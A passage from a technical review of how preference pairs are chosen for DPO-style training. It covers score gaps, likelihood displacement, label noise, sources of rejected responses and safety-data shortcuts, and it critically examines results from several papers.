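Computing these inner products for every candidate pair would be too expensive. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that the two gradients are nearly orthogonal and equally long, which reduces the expression to a multiple of q⁺ − q⁻. At the start, the method simply prefers the pair with the largest quality gap. Later, it also takes into account the gradient weight and how far the model has moved from the one that generated the candidates. (They describe the gradient weight as reducing the influence of low-margin pairs, but σ(−m) is largest for those pairs.)

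The orthogonality assumption fails for the pairs most at risk of displacement. For the earlier pair, with ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and an inner product of 5, if the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the full expression is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−4) = −3.2. It therefore predicts harm where the simplified one predicts a benefit. But the full expression is also only a rough estimate from two responses. Subtracting 0.7 from both scores changes it to +0.3, although shifting every score by the same amount shouldn't affect which training step is best.

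An appendix extends the argument to gradients with bounded correlation. Jin and colleagues also report better style matching than standard DPO variants on personalized writing. This result supports selecting pairs by quality gap more than by gradient alignment, because the selection rule does not measure the angle between the gradients.

### How much of the conflict remains

| Work | Gap | Pairs it favors for DPO or SimPO |
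| --- | --- | --- |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Judge model's scores | Large |
| Chen, Lin and colleagues | Reward model's scores | Large |
| Jin and colleagues | External quality score | Large |
| Huang, Wu and colleagues | Reward model's scores and log-probability per token | Large in the first, small in the second |
| Gao and colleagues | Implicit rewards, through validation loss | Large |
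| Qi and colleagues | Implicit rewards, signed | Small or negative |

Every study that uses external quality scores favors large gaps. Studies disagree over implicit rewards from a model that has already had preference training. When ranking pairs by these rewards, Gao and colleagues keep the opposite end of the ranking from Qi and colleagues.

In the direct comparison by Qi and colleagues, selecting pairs with small gaps did better by 1.3 to 3.1 points, but both methods kept only 10% of the data. Keeping the easiest tenth leaves mostly pairs from which the model has little to learn, while dropping the hardest half would remove doubtful pairs and still leave many informative ones. Each rule could therefore work when a different share of the data is kept. Results for SelectiveDPO are also erratic. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a length-controlled win rate of 3.3% for it on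 Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 19.5% for DPO, which looks more like a failed run than a fair test.

### Does a small score gap mean similar responses?

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* attributes the harm from small-gap pairs to likelihood displacement, assuming that responses with close scores are similar. Its own measurement contradicts that assumption. Using BGE, a general-purpose embedding model, it found a negative correlation between the score gap and the distance between the two responses' embeddings, so pairs with close scores were, if anything, further apart in meaning.

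The paper calls this counterintuitive and suspects the embedding model. But the result could also be real. Open-ended questions allow many good answers, like the curry and the salad, that differ in content but not in score. Factual questions tend to produce answers that look alike even when one is wrong. (The signs of these correlations do need checking. The paper also reports that a larger score gap goes with a higher validation DPO loss, which would make large-gap pairs the harder ones to learn.)

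A general embedding also differs from the hidden embeddings of the model being trained, which are the ones that matter for displacement. The paper computed CHES scores for the same dataset, so correlating them with the score gaps would have been a better test, but it does not report this correlation.

### MixDPO

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes MixDPO, which trains on small-gap pairs with a different loss instead of discarding them. MixDPO sorts the pairs from the largest score gap to the smallest and runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then runs SFT on only the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs. At a batch size of 128, this comes to about 420 DPO updates followed by 58 SFT updates.

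The results below are for Llama-3-8B, with win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent:

| Training | Length-controlled | Raw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting SFT model) | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| DPOP | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 | 30.4 |
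| SFT on all chosen responses | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 |

MixDPO's lead is large, but every other remedy for displacement did worse than plain DPO on the length-controlled measure. The paper describes a learning-rate search for MixDPO but not for DPOP or the SFT term, so these baselines may be weak. They probably also did worse because UltraFeedback's chosen responses are poor targets for imitation. SFT on all of them left the model far below its starting point, and an SFT term pulls DPO in the same direction. None of these comparisons includes the log-probabilities of chosen responses, so they don't show how much displacement each method prevented.

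Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6% with Llama-3-8B, against 20.4% for DPO, and with Mistral-7B the two were about equal. MixDPO did better on grade-school math problems with Mistral-7B, where it left accuracy at 38.5%, while DPO lowered it to 30.5% and SelectiveDPO to 28.5%. The math scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of over 3 points.

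The extra SFT helps only when it uses relatively few pairs. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 sends 18,653 pairs to SFT and cuts the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At a threshold of 1.5, with 30,653 pairs, the win rate is 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. So the SFT stage may help mainly as a brief correction after DPO. The paper suggests that it counteracts DPO's tendency towards long answers. This fits an ablation where the stage raised the length-controlled win rate but not the raw one.

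If that is the explanation, the difficulty of the SFT pairs might not matter. One experiment comes close to testing this by swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and SFT on somewhat easier ones. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, below that of plain DPO. But the swap changed the data for both stages, so the drop could come from training on the hardest pairs in DPO or from using different responses for SFT. Keeping the hardest pairs out of both stages and running SFT on a random tenth of the others would separate these two causes.

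If the dataset already has ratings, MixDPO avoids the 50 minutes of CHES scoring and the 20 minutes that SelectiveDPO needs for its validation losses. Both are substantial compared with the training itself, which took about 40 minutes for the full dataset on the same number of GPUs. For a dataset that had only reward-model scores, new ratings from GPT-4o-mini gave a length-controlled win rate of 29.5%, against 29.0% with the existing scores, so the new ratings hardly seem worth paying for.

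### Why easy-to-hard ordering might help

Sorting pairs from easy to hard improved DPO even without the SFT stage. The usual argument for such a curriculum is that clear examples prepare the model for subtle ones. A simpler possibility is that sorting nearly discards the hardest pairs. The paper used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero during training. If one schedule covers a sorted epoch, the model trains on the last tenth of the pairs at an average of about 0.8% of the peak rate.

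The exchange experiment is consistent with this. Its raw win rate of 30.3% was far above DPO's 16.8% and almost equal to SelectiveDPO's 30.4%, so sorting probably accounts for much of the raw improvement. A run with a constant learning rate, or one sorted from hard to easy, would show whether the order itself matters.

### ComPO

Chen and colleagues also keep difficult pairs. They call a pair noisy when the reference model gives both responses similar log-probabilities. They train on noisy pairs with ComPO (comparison-based preference optimization), which they introduced at NeurIPS 2025 and extended in 2026, and on the others with an ordinary method such as DPO.

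ComPO updates the model without computing the gradient of a preference loss. It makes a small random change to the weights of the model's output layer and checks whether the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. It repeats this with many random changes, combines the yes-or-no results into one direction, sets the small entries of that direction to zero, and moves the weights along it.

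Suppose the chosen and rejected responses start at log-probabilities of −40 and −42:

| Random change | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap | Passes ComPO's check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −39.9 | −42.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| B | −40.1 | −42.6 | 0.5 | No |
| C | −39.6 | −41.9 | 0.3 | No |

The DPO loss would favor B, which widens the gap most but displaces the chosen response. ComPO accepts only A.

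To first order, a random change passes ComPO's checks on a single pair if its inner product is positive with the gradient g_w and negative with g_l. If all directions are equally likely, the share of changes that pass is the angle between the two gradients divided by 360°. This share is 25% for orthogonal gradients but only about 5% at a cosine of 0.95, so ComPO needs many more random changes when the responses are very similar. By symmetry, the average change that passes points in the direction of Yuan and colleagues' normalized preference optimization, which divides each gradient by its length. Apart from the effect of dropping small entries, ComPO therefore roughly estimates that direction without computing gradients.

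Changing only the output layer may protect the chosen response further, because it leaves the hidden embeddings fixed. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, displacement between single tokens came from movement of those embeddings. The restriction also saves computation, since one pass through the rest of the network can in principle be reused for every random change. ComPO also doesn't need memory for gradients.

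The 2026 extension also samples unlabeled responses from the model during training, uses them to estimate how far the model has moved from the reference model, and adjusts the step size based on that estimate. Chen and colleagues report higher length-controlled win rates than existing methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and changes in pair likelihoods consistent with less displacement. Leaving the noisy pairs out of DPO barely changed win rates, so any benefit from ComPO would have to come mostly from what it learns from those pairs.

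ComPO's convergence proof assumes that the checks agree with an underlying alignment objective. If a pair is mislabeled, the checks conflict with that objective, and ComPO will reliably make the worse response more likely and the better one less likely.

### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

Pairs with a small score gap could harm training because many are mislabeled, even if their responses aren't similar. Suppose a judge's error on the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1 point. If one response is truly better by 3 points, the judge picks the wrong one about 0.1% of the time. If it is better by 0.5 points, the judge picks the wrong one about 31% of the time. If the updates are otherwise alike, each wrong label cancels a correct one, so pairs with a true difference of 0.5 provide about 38% as much net signal as correctly labeled pairs. About half of UltraFeedback's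 pairs have a score gap below 1.

Of the 7,387 pairs below the threshold, which MixDPO sends to SFT, at least 4,000 are probably exact ties, in which the choice of "chosen" response is arbitrary. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* drew that many tied pairs from UltraFeedback for another experiment, 2,000 high-scoring and 2,000 low-scoring. DPO on a tied pair depends on the arbitrary choice, while SFT on one of the responses doesn't, so the label-noise explanation would predict MixDPO's advantage.

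After DPO on the tied pairs, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% with the high-scoring pairs and to 2.9% with the low-scoring ones. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. Arbitrary labels did no dramatic damage, but this is a weak test because 2,000 pairs make only about 16 updates.

Chen, Lin and colleagues blame label noise for their image results too, since two images with scores of 0.07 and 0.05 may differ by less than the error in human judgments. This explanation fits less well if ImageReward also measured the outcome, because the labels would then be correct by the test's own standard. To address the noise, they weight each image by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the average for its prompt. In the example with four images, the weights are about 1.7 for the best and −0.5 to −0.6 for the other three. Training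 with these weights barely distinguishes between near-ties, and it beat training on only the pairs with the widest score gaps.

The results of Qi and colleagues suggest that label noise is not the whole explanation. Their signed ranking should favor mislabeled pairs, yet it slightly outperformed random selection. Perhaps their scoring model was wrong often enough that many of the labels that conflicted with its scores were correct.

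An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying similarity and score gap independently and having people check the labels. If similarity causes the harm, pairs like the two proofs that differ by one sign should lower the chosen response's probability even though their labels are certain. If wrong labels cause it, pairs like the curry and the salad should do more harm, and correcting or removing their doubtful labels should undo it.

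## Where rejected responses should come from

Developers who generate their own preference data can choose where each rejected response comes from, and so roughly how much it differs from the chosen one. For the proof that x² − 6x + 10 is always positive, the rejected response could be the model's own attempt with one wrong sign, a smaller model's attempt that only tries a few values of x, a draft that an editor corrected into the chosen proof, or random text.

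A common method takes the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model being trained, on the theory that a model learns most from its own mistakes. Cai and colleagues tested this and found that rejected responses from smaller models worked better.

### Mistakes by smaller models

They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters to write code. Each model first went through SFT on 75,752 correct solutions by GPT-4o, then through one epoch of DPO on 24,248 other prompts at β = 0.1. The chosen response was another verified GPT-4o solution, and the rejected response failed at least one unit test. For each model size, only the source of the rejected responses changed.

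Two sources were as large as the model being trained: the original instruction-tuned model, and the same model after SFT, from which DPO starts. The others were smaller Qwen2.5 models. The scores are the average percentage of 5,000 held-out problems solved over four sampled attempts:

| Model trained | More SFT, no DPO | DPO, smaller models' mistakes | DPO, original model's mistakes | DPO, SFT model's mistakes |
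| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4 to 58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 61.6 to 62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.7 to 65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 66.7 to 67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

All 18 combinations with a smaller source outperformed both kinds of the model's own mistakes. Generating the rejected responses from the smaller source took an estimated 0.9% to 50.1% of the compute that the original model of the same size needed.

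For the three smaller students, DPO with the model's own mistakes as rejected responses did worse than continuing SFT on the chosen responses. The 7B and 14B models ended below their pre-DPO scores of 55.6 and 60.2. Training against these responses therefore did harm, and rejected responses from a smaller model work better partly because they avoid that harm.

The advantage depends on how the problems are scored. When the 72B model always took its most likely next token, it scored 68.3% after training on the original model's mistakes and 68.1% to 68.6% after training on smaller models' mistakes. Differences in the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts were also small, and at 14B the SFT model's own mistakes gave better results than those of three of the four smaller models. Training a model on its own mistakes therefore seems to reduce how consistently it solves problems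 more than how many it can solve. Perhaps lowering the probability of responses that the model often produces spreads its samples over more alternatives, many of them wrong.

The results on mathematics were similar but weaker. The 14B model scored 82.0% to 83.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rejected responses came from smaller Qwen models, against 81.3% and 80.9% when they were its own mistakes. For the 72B model, three of the four smaller Qwen models led to scores 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than its own mistakes did, a negligible difference on 500 problems.

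Cai and colleagues also mixed two sources for the 14B model, drawing each rejected response at random from either Llama-3.2-1B or the original 14B model:

| Share from Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |

In a second mixture, with Qwen2.5-3B, the score rose from 59.58 to 62.63. The two runs at 0% used the same source and differed by only 0.15 points, so the rise is unlikely to be noise. About half of the gain came from replacing the first quarter of the model's own mistakes.

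### Reassigned, shuffled and random text

To find out which part of the smaller models' responses helped, Cai and colleagues removed the responses' content in stages. They first moved each response to a different prompt, renamed its function to match, and checked that it failed the new prompt's tests. Then they shuffled the tokens of this reassigned code, which destroyed the program but kept its vocabulary. Finally, they replaced the code with gibberish of the same length.

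| Model trained | Source | Gibberish | Shuffled | Reassigned | Original prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Qwen 0.5B | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | Qwen 3B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | Qwen 7B | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | Qwen 7B | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected responses worked about as well as more SFT on the chosen responses, except at 7B, where it scored a point higher. It also worked better than using the models' own mistakes at every size except 72B. For the 14B model, rejected responses from the 3B model scored 3.1 points higher than the 14B model's own mistakes. Gibberish accounts for 1.3 of those points, using code written for the wrong prompt adds 1.1, and matching the code to its prompt adds the remaining 0.7.

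The weak result for gibberish fits what happens when pairs saturate, since training suppressed it more strongly than any of the real code.

More surprisingly, shuffled code, which contains no program, produced 40% to 93% of the gain over gibberish that reassigned code did. Cai and colleagues conclude that code vocabulary carries a useful training signal. Another possibility is that the model takes longer to separate shuffled code from working code, so these pairs keep a large gradient weight for longer.

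### Likelihood under the reference model

For each model size, sources whose responses were more likely under the reference model tended to give lower scores. The correlations ranged from −0.75 to −0.97, though each covers only five to eight sources. To vary likelihood without changing the source, Cai and colleagues sampled eight candidates per prompt and selected one with a preference for low likelihood, one with a preference for high likelihood, and one without regard to likelihood. They kept a prompt only if the three responses passed the same fraction of tests and differed by at most 32 tokens in length.

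These are the 14B model's scores:

| Source | Low likelihood | No preference | High likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 63.34 | 63.08 | 62.75 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 63.14 | 62.39 | 61.88 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.12 | 62.86 | 62.66 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.10 | 62.07 | 61.47 |
| Original 14B | 59.91 | 59.42 | 59.46 |

Low-likelihood rejected responses beat high-likelihood ones for every source, but likelihood explains only a small part of the difference between sources. The original 14B model's low-likelihood mistakes had an average log-probability of −0.36 per token, compared with −0.18 for the 7B model's high-likelihood mistakes. If likelihood were the main cause, the 14B model's mistakes should have done better, but they scored 1.6 points lower. Gibberish also shows that low likelihood isn't enough by itself.

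### The linearized argument

Cai and colleagues derive these experiments from the linear approximation of DPO introduced earlier, in which each response has a fixed feature vector. Let û be the unit vector in parameter space along which the model's expected test score rises fastest. If a rejected response with vector g_l replaces one with vector g_0, the first DPO update changes along g_0 − g_l. The replacement helps to the extent that this change points along û:

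k = ⟨û, g_0 − g_l⟩

The average of k over a source's responses is its net transfer, κ. If four replacements have k values of 3, 2, 1 and −2, κ is 1. The paper also writes κ as a(1 − 2c), where a is the average absolute value of k, here 2, and c is the share of the total absolute value that comes from negative k, here 2/8. A source can therefore help even if some of its responses have negative k, as long as c is below one half.

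After training, the gain over the comparison source is at least Kκ − E. K grows in proportion to the total step size and E grows with its square, so any source with positive κ outperforms the comparison source if training is short enough. A mixture's κ is the weighted average of its sources' κ values, which motivated the mixture experiment.

However, nobody observes κ directly, and the theory doesn't imply that κ is higher for smaller models. The bound would still hold if their mistakes had turned out worse than the student's own.

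One of the paper's examples shows when a near miss should be a better rejected response. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the chosen program is max(xs). A near miss, max(0, max(xs)), fails only when every number is negative, while min(xs) is a much cruder mistake. The chosen program and the near miss both use the maximum, so this part cancels in the update and DPO only discourages the zero. Rejecting min(xs) instead teaches the model to prefer the maximum to the minimum. A model that already returns the maximum but sometimes adds the zero therefore has more to learn from the near miss.

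### More than similarity changes between sources

Changing the source of the rejected responses in these experiments also changes their quality, typical errors, length and likelihood, not only their similarity to the chosen response. For example, the 0.5B model's incorrect responses averaged 467 tokens, while those of the other Qwen models averaged 240 to 305. The results are good evidence for using smaller models to generate rejected responses in this recipe, but they don't show that lower similarity to the chosen response causes the improvement.

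These results also count against likelihood displacement as the explanation. On a fixed set of 512 prompts, the log-probability of chosen responses under the 14B model fell by an average of 6.8 after training on the SFT model's own mistakes and by 10.2 after training on the 3B model's mistakes, even though the 3B model's mistakes produced much better results. Across sources, the size of this fall was almost uncorrelated with the gain in accuracy. Reward calibration, Chen, Wu and colleagues' method for rebalancing the chosen and rejected gradients, didn't remove the difference between sources.

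### Revising one response to get the other

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue for pairs of similar responses. If two responses differ in many ways, the label doesn't show which difference made one of them better, and training can reinforce an irrelevant difference. Their method, CLAIR, uses a response from the model being trained as the rejected response. A stronger model then improves that response with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen one.

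They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and compared CLAIR with three other sources of pairs. Overlap is the number of tokens that the two responses share, as a percentage of all the distinct tokens in either. The last two columns show the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints:

| Chosen and rejected responses | Overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
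| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over the model's own response | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two of the model's own responses, ranked by a judge | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two responses from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's unrevised answer over the model's own response | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The first and last rows both pair a chosen response from GPT-4-turbo with a rejected one from the model itself. Revision improved the result by 5.55 points with DPO and 9.35 with APO-zero, which is good evidence that irrelevant differences do harm. But the revisions weren't very minimal. They changed an average of 1,108 characters and overlapped with the originals only slightly more than two independent responses from the same model overlap with each other.

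The best result also depends on the loss. APO-zero is

loss = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards. Each response gets its own gradient weight, σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is largest at a reward of zero. At the first step the two weights are equal, as in DPO, so APO-zero gives no extra protection against gradient entanglement at that point. Once the rejected reward has fallen to −2 while the chosen one is still at zero, the chosen gradient has 2.4 times the weight of the rejected one. With plain DPO, the revised pairs did worse than two of the model's own responses ranked by a judge.

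The lead of revisions over other data was also smaller on a newer version of the benchmark, where APO-zero gained 5.95 points with revisions and 5.35 with the model's own ranked responses. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints on the same test probably inflates all of these gains, although revisions with APO-zero also had the highest average across checkpoints on both versions.

### Pairs of weak responses

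A chosen response doesn't have to be better than what the model already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* demonstrates this with a toy task that counts the bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings before training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When the chosen and rejected responses both had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average.

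In the paper, the same approach also worked for general training. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT with responses from Qwen2.5-3B always preferred to those from Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. That is slightly above the 63.0 from training on the original Tülu 3 data, which was made using much larger models and a GPT-4o judge. Qwen2.5-3B itself averages only 57.5.

Bigger models weren't always better sources. Training Tülu on responses from Qwen2.5-72B paired with responses from the 32B or 14B version made it worse, and the log-probabilities of both responses fell. The paper suggests that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering their probabilities trains the model away from good behavior. These pairs also had a small quality gap, and gains grew with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale.

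### Chosen quality against contrast

Pan and colleagues reach a different conclusion with the same starting model. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they used a reward model to rank five responses from best to worst, and they measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. When the worst response was always rejected, changing the chosen response from a low-ranked one to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected response varied.

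A second experiment more carefully separates the quality of the chosen responses from the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant added 7.1 and 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

They offer a formula to explain this. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

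π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this is exactly π_w, so the trained model can't be better than its chosen responses. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that chosen quality limits DPO in general. But at smaller β, the formula allows the model to be much better than them. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses are good, compared with 50% of the rejected and reference responses, and π_w and π_l differ in no other way. At β = 1, the trained model gives good responses 60% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it does so about 98% of the time. The same amplification could explain the 81 headings.

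Results from weak pairs are also evidence against a general ceiling. Tülu trained on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues got by pairing the best responses with the worst, though with many more prompts. The quality of the chosen responses may matter most when it is well below the model's own level, or when the gap between chosen and rejected responses is already large enough.

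Pan and colleagues have another result that bears directly on using the model's own responses as rejected ones. For any model, the gradients of its own responses' log-probabilities average to zero:

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

If developers keep drawing fresh rejected responses from the model during training, the effect of those responses on the model's updates cancels out on average when β is small. Training is then approximately SFT on the chosen responses, with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% on another dataset, while plain SFT on the chosen responses scored 35.8% and 18.7%.

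Cai and colleagues found that the 7B, 14B and 32B models did worse when trained with their own mistakes as rejected responses than when given more SFT. But the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because they kept only incorrect responses, whose gradients need not average to zero, and never replaced them as the model changed.

### Shortcuts in safety data

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of response pairs for safety training. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, then tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Attacks succeeded least often when the model generated several responses itself and a reward model picked the best and worst as the pair. The next best method ranked responses from many models in the same way. Attacks succeeded most often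 when the model's own response was paired with one from a stronger model or one that humans preferred.

On five general benchmarks, the sources made little difference. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, were all between 0.56 and 0.58, so a developer who checked only these scores wouldn't see the problem.

When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial features of GPT-4o's writing instead of what makes a response safe. Across their datasets, pairs that were easier to classify tended to produce less safe models.

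This explanation is plausible, but direct pairing also labels the stronger model's response as better without checking. Some of the rejected responses may therefore be good refusals, which DPO then makes less likely. The code experiments avoid this problem because every rejected program failed a test.

Training a model on its own responses can also make it less safe. In the refusal study by Razin and colleagues, models trained on their own responses refused less often, probably because most pairs contained two refusals. Pairing the best and worst of several responses may produce more pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

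### Mixing own and other models' pairs

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared on-policy pairs, in which both responses come from the model, with off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy training had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics questions and 7.0 points higher on coding questions, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, so the figures for single categories are rough.

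Drawing half of the pairs from each source worked better overall, with the same total number of pairs:

| Starting model | Dataset | Off-policy | On-policy | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

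The mixture won in all four cases, but this doesn't test rejected responses alone, because both responses in a pair change with the source. Pan and colleagues came closer to such a test by using the model's own responses for 10% of the rejected ones. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

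### When to use near or distant responses

Cai and colleagues found that the model's own responses were the worst source of rejected code, but Li and Khashabi found that on-policy pairs worked better than off-policy pairs for coding. The chosen responses probably explain the difference. When both responses come from the model, they share its usual style and methods, so these largely cancel in the update and what remains is mainly the difference the judge preferred. When the chosen response comes from GPT-4o and the rejected one from the model, the update also pushes the model away from its usual way of writing, including the parts that were fine. Rerunning Cai and colleagues' experiment with the model's own correct solutions as chosen responses would test this explanation.

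For developers using plain DPO to train a model on a stronger model's answers, the evidence therefore favors rejected responses that differ more from the chosen ones, such as a smaller model's failed attempts. The evidence is strongest for code, where tests can confirm that the rejected response is wrong. Random text is too different to add much beyond SFT. If the developer also controls the chosen response, revising the model's own answer is a reasonable alternative, but the large gain from this came with APO-zero, not DPO.

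Near misses make more sense when both responses come from the model and a reliable check can tell them apart, as in mathematics, code and some safety training. They should also become more useful as the model improves, because a strong model has few crude mistakes left to unlearn. This prediction rests more on the max(xs) example than on experiments, and the 72B results don't confirm it, since smaller models' mistakes still had the advantage on sampled code. For open-ended writing, where good answers can differ widely, pairs from other models did slightly better.

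The choice of loss also depends on the starting model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed a second loss, APO-down, for chosen responses that are worse than what the model already writes. It lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more. On pairs from mostly weaker models, training with APO-down improved the model by 2.70 points, compared with 1.10 for DPO, but on GPT-4-turbo's revisions it made the model worse.
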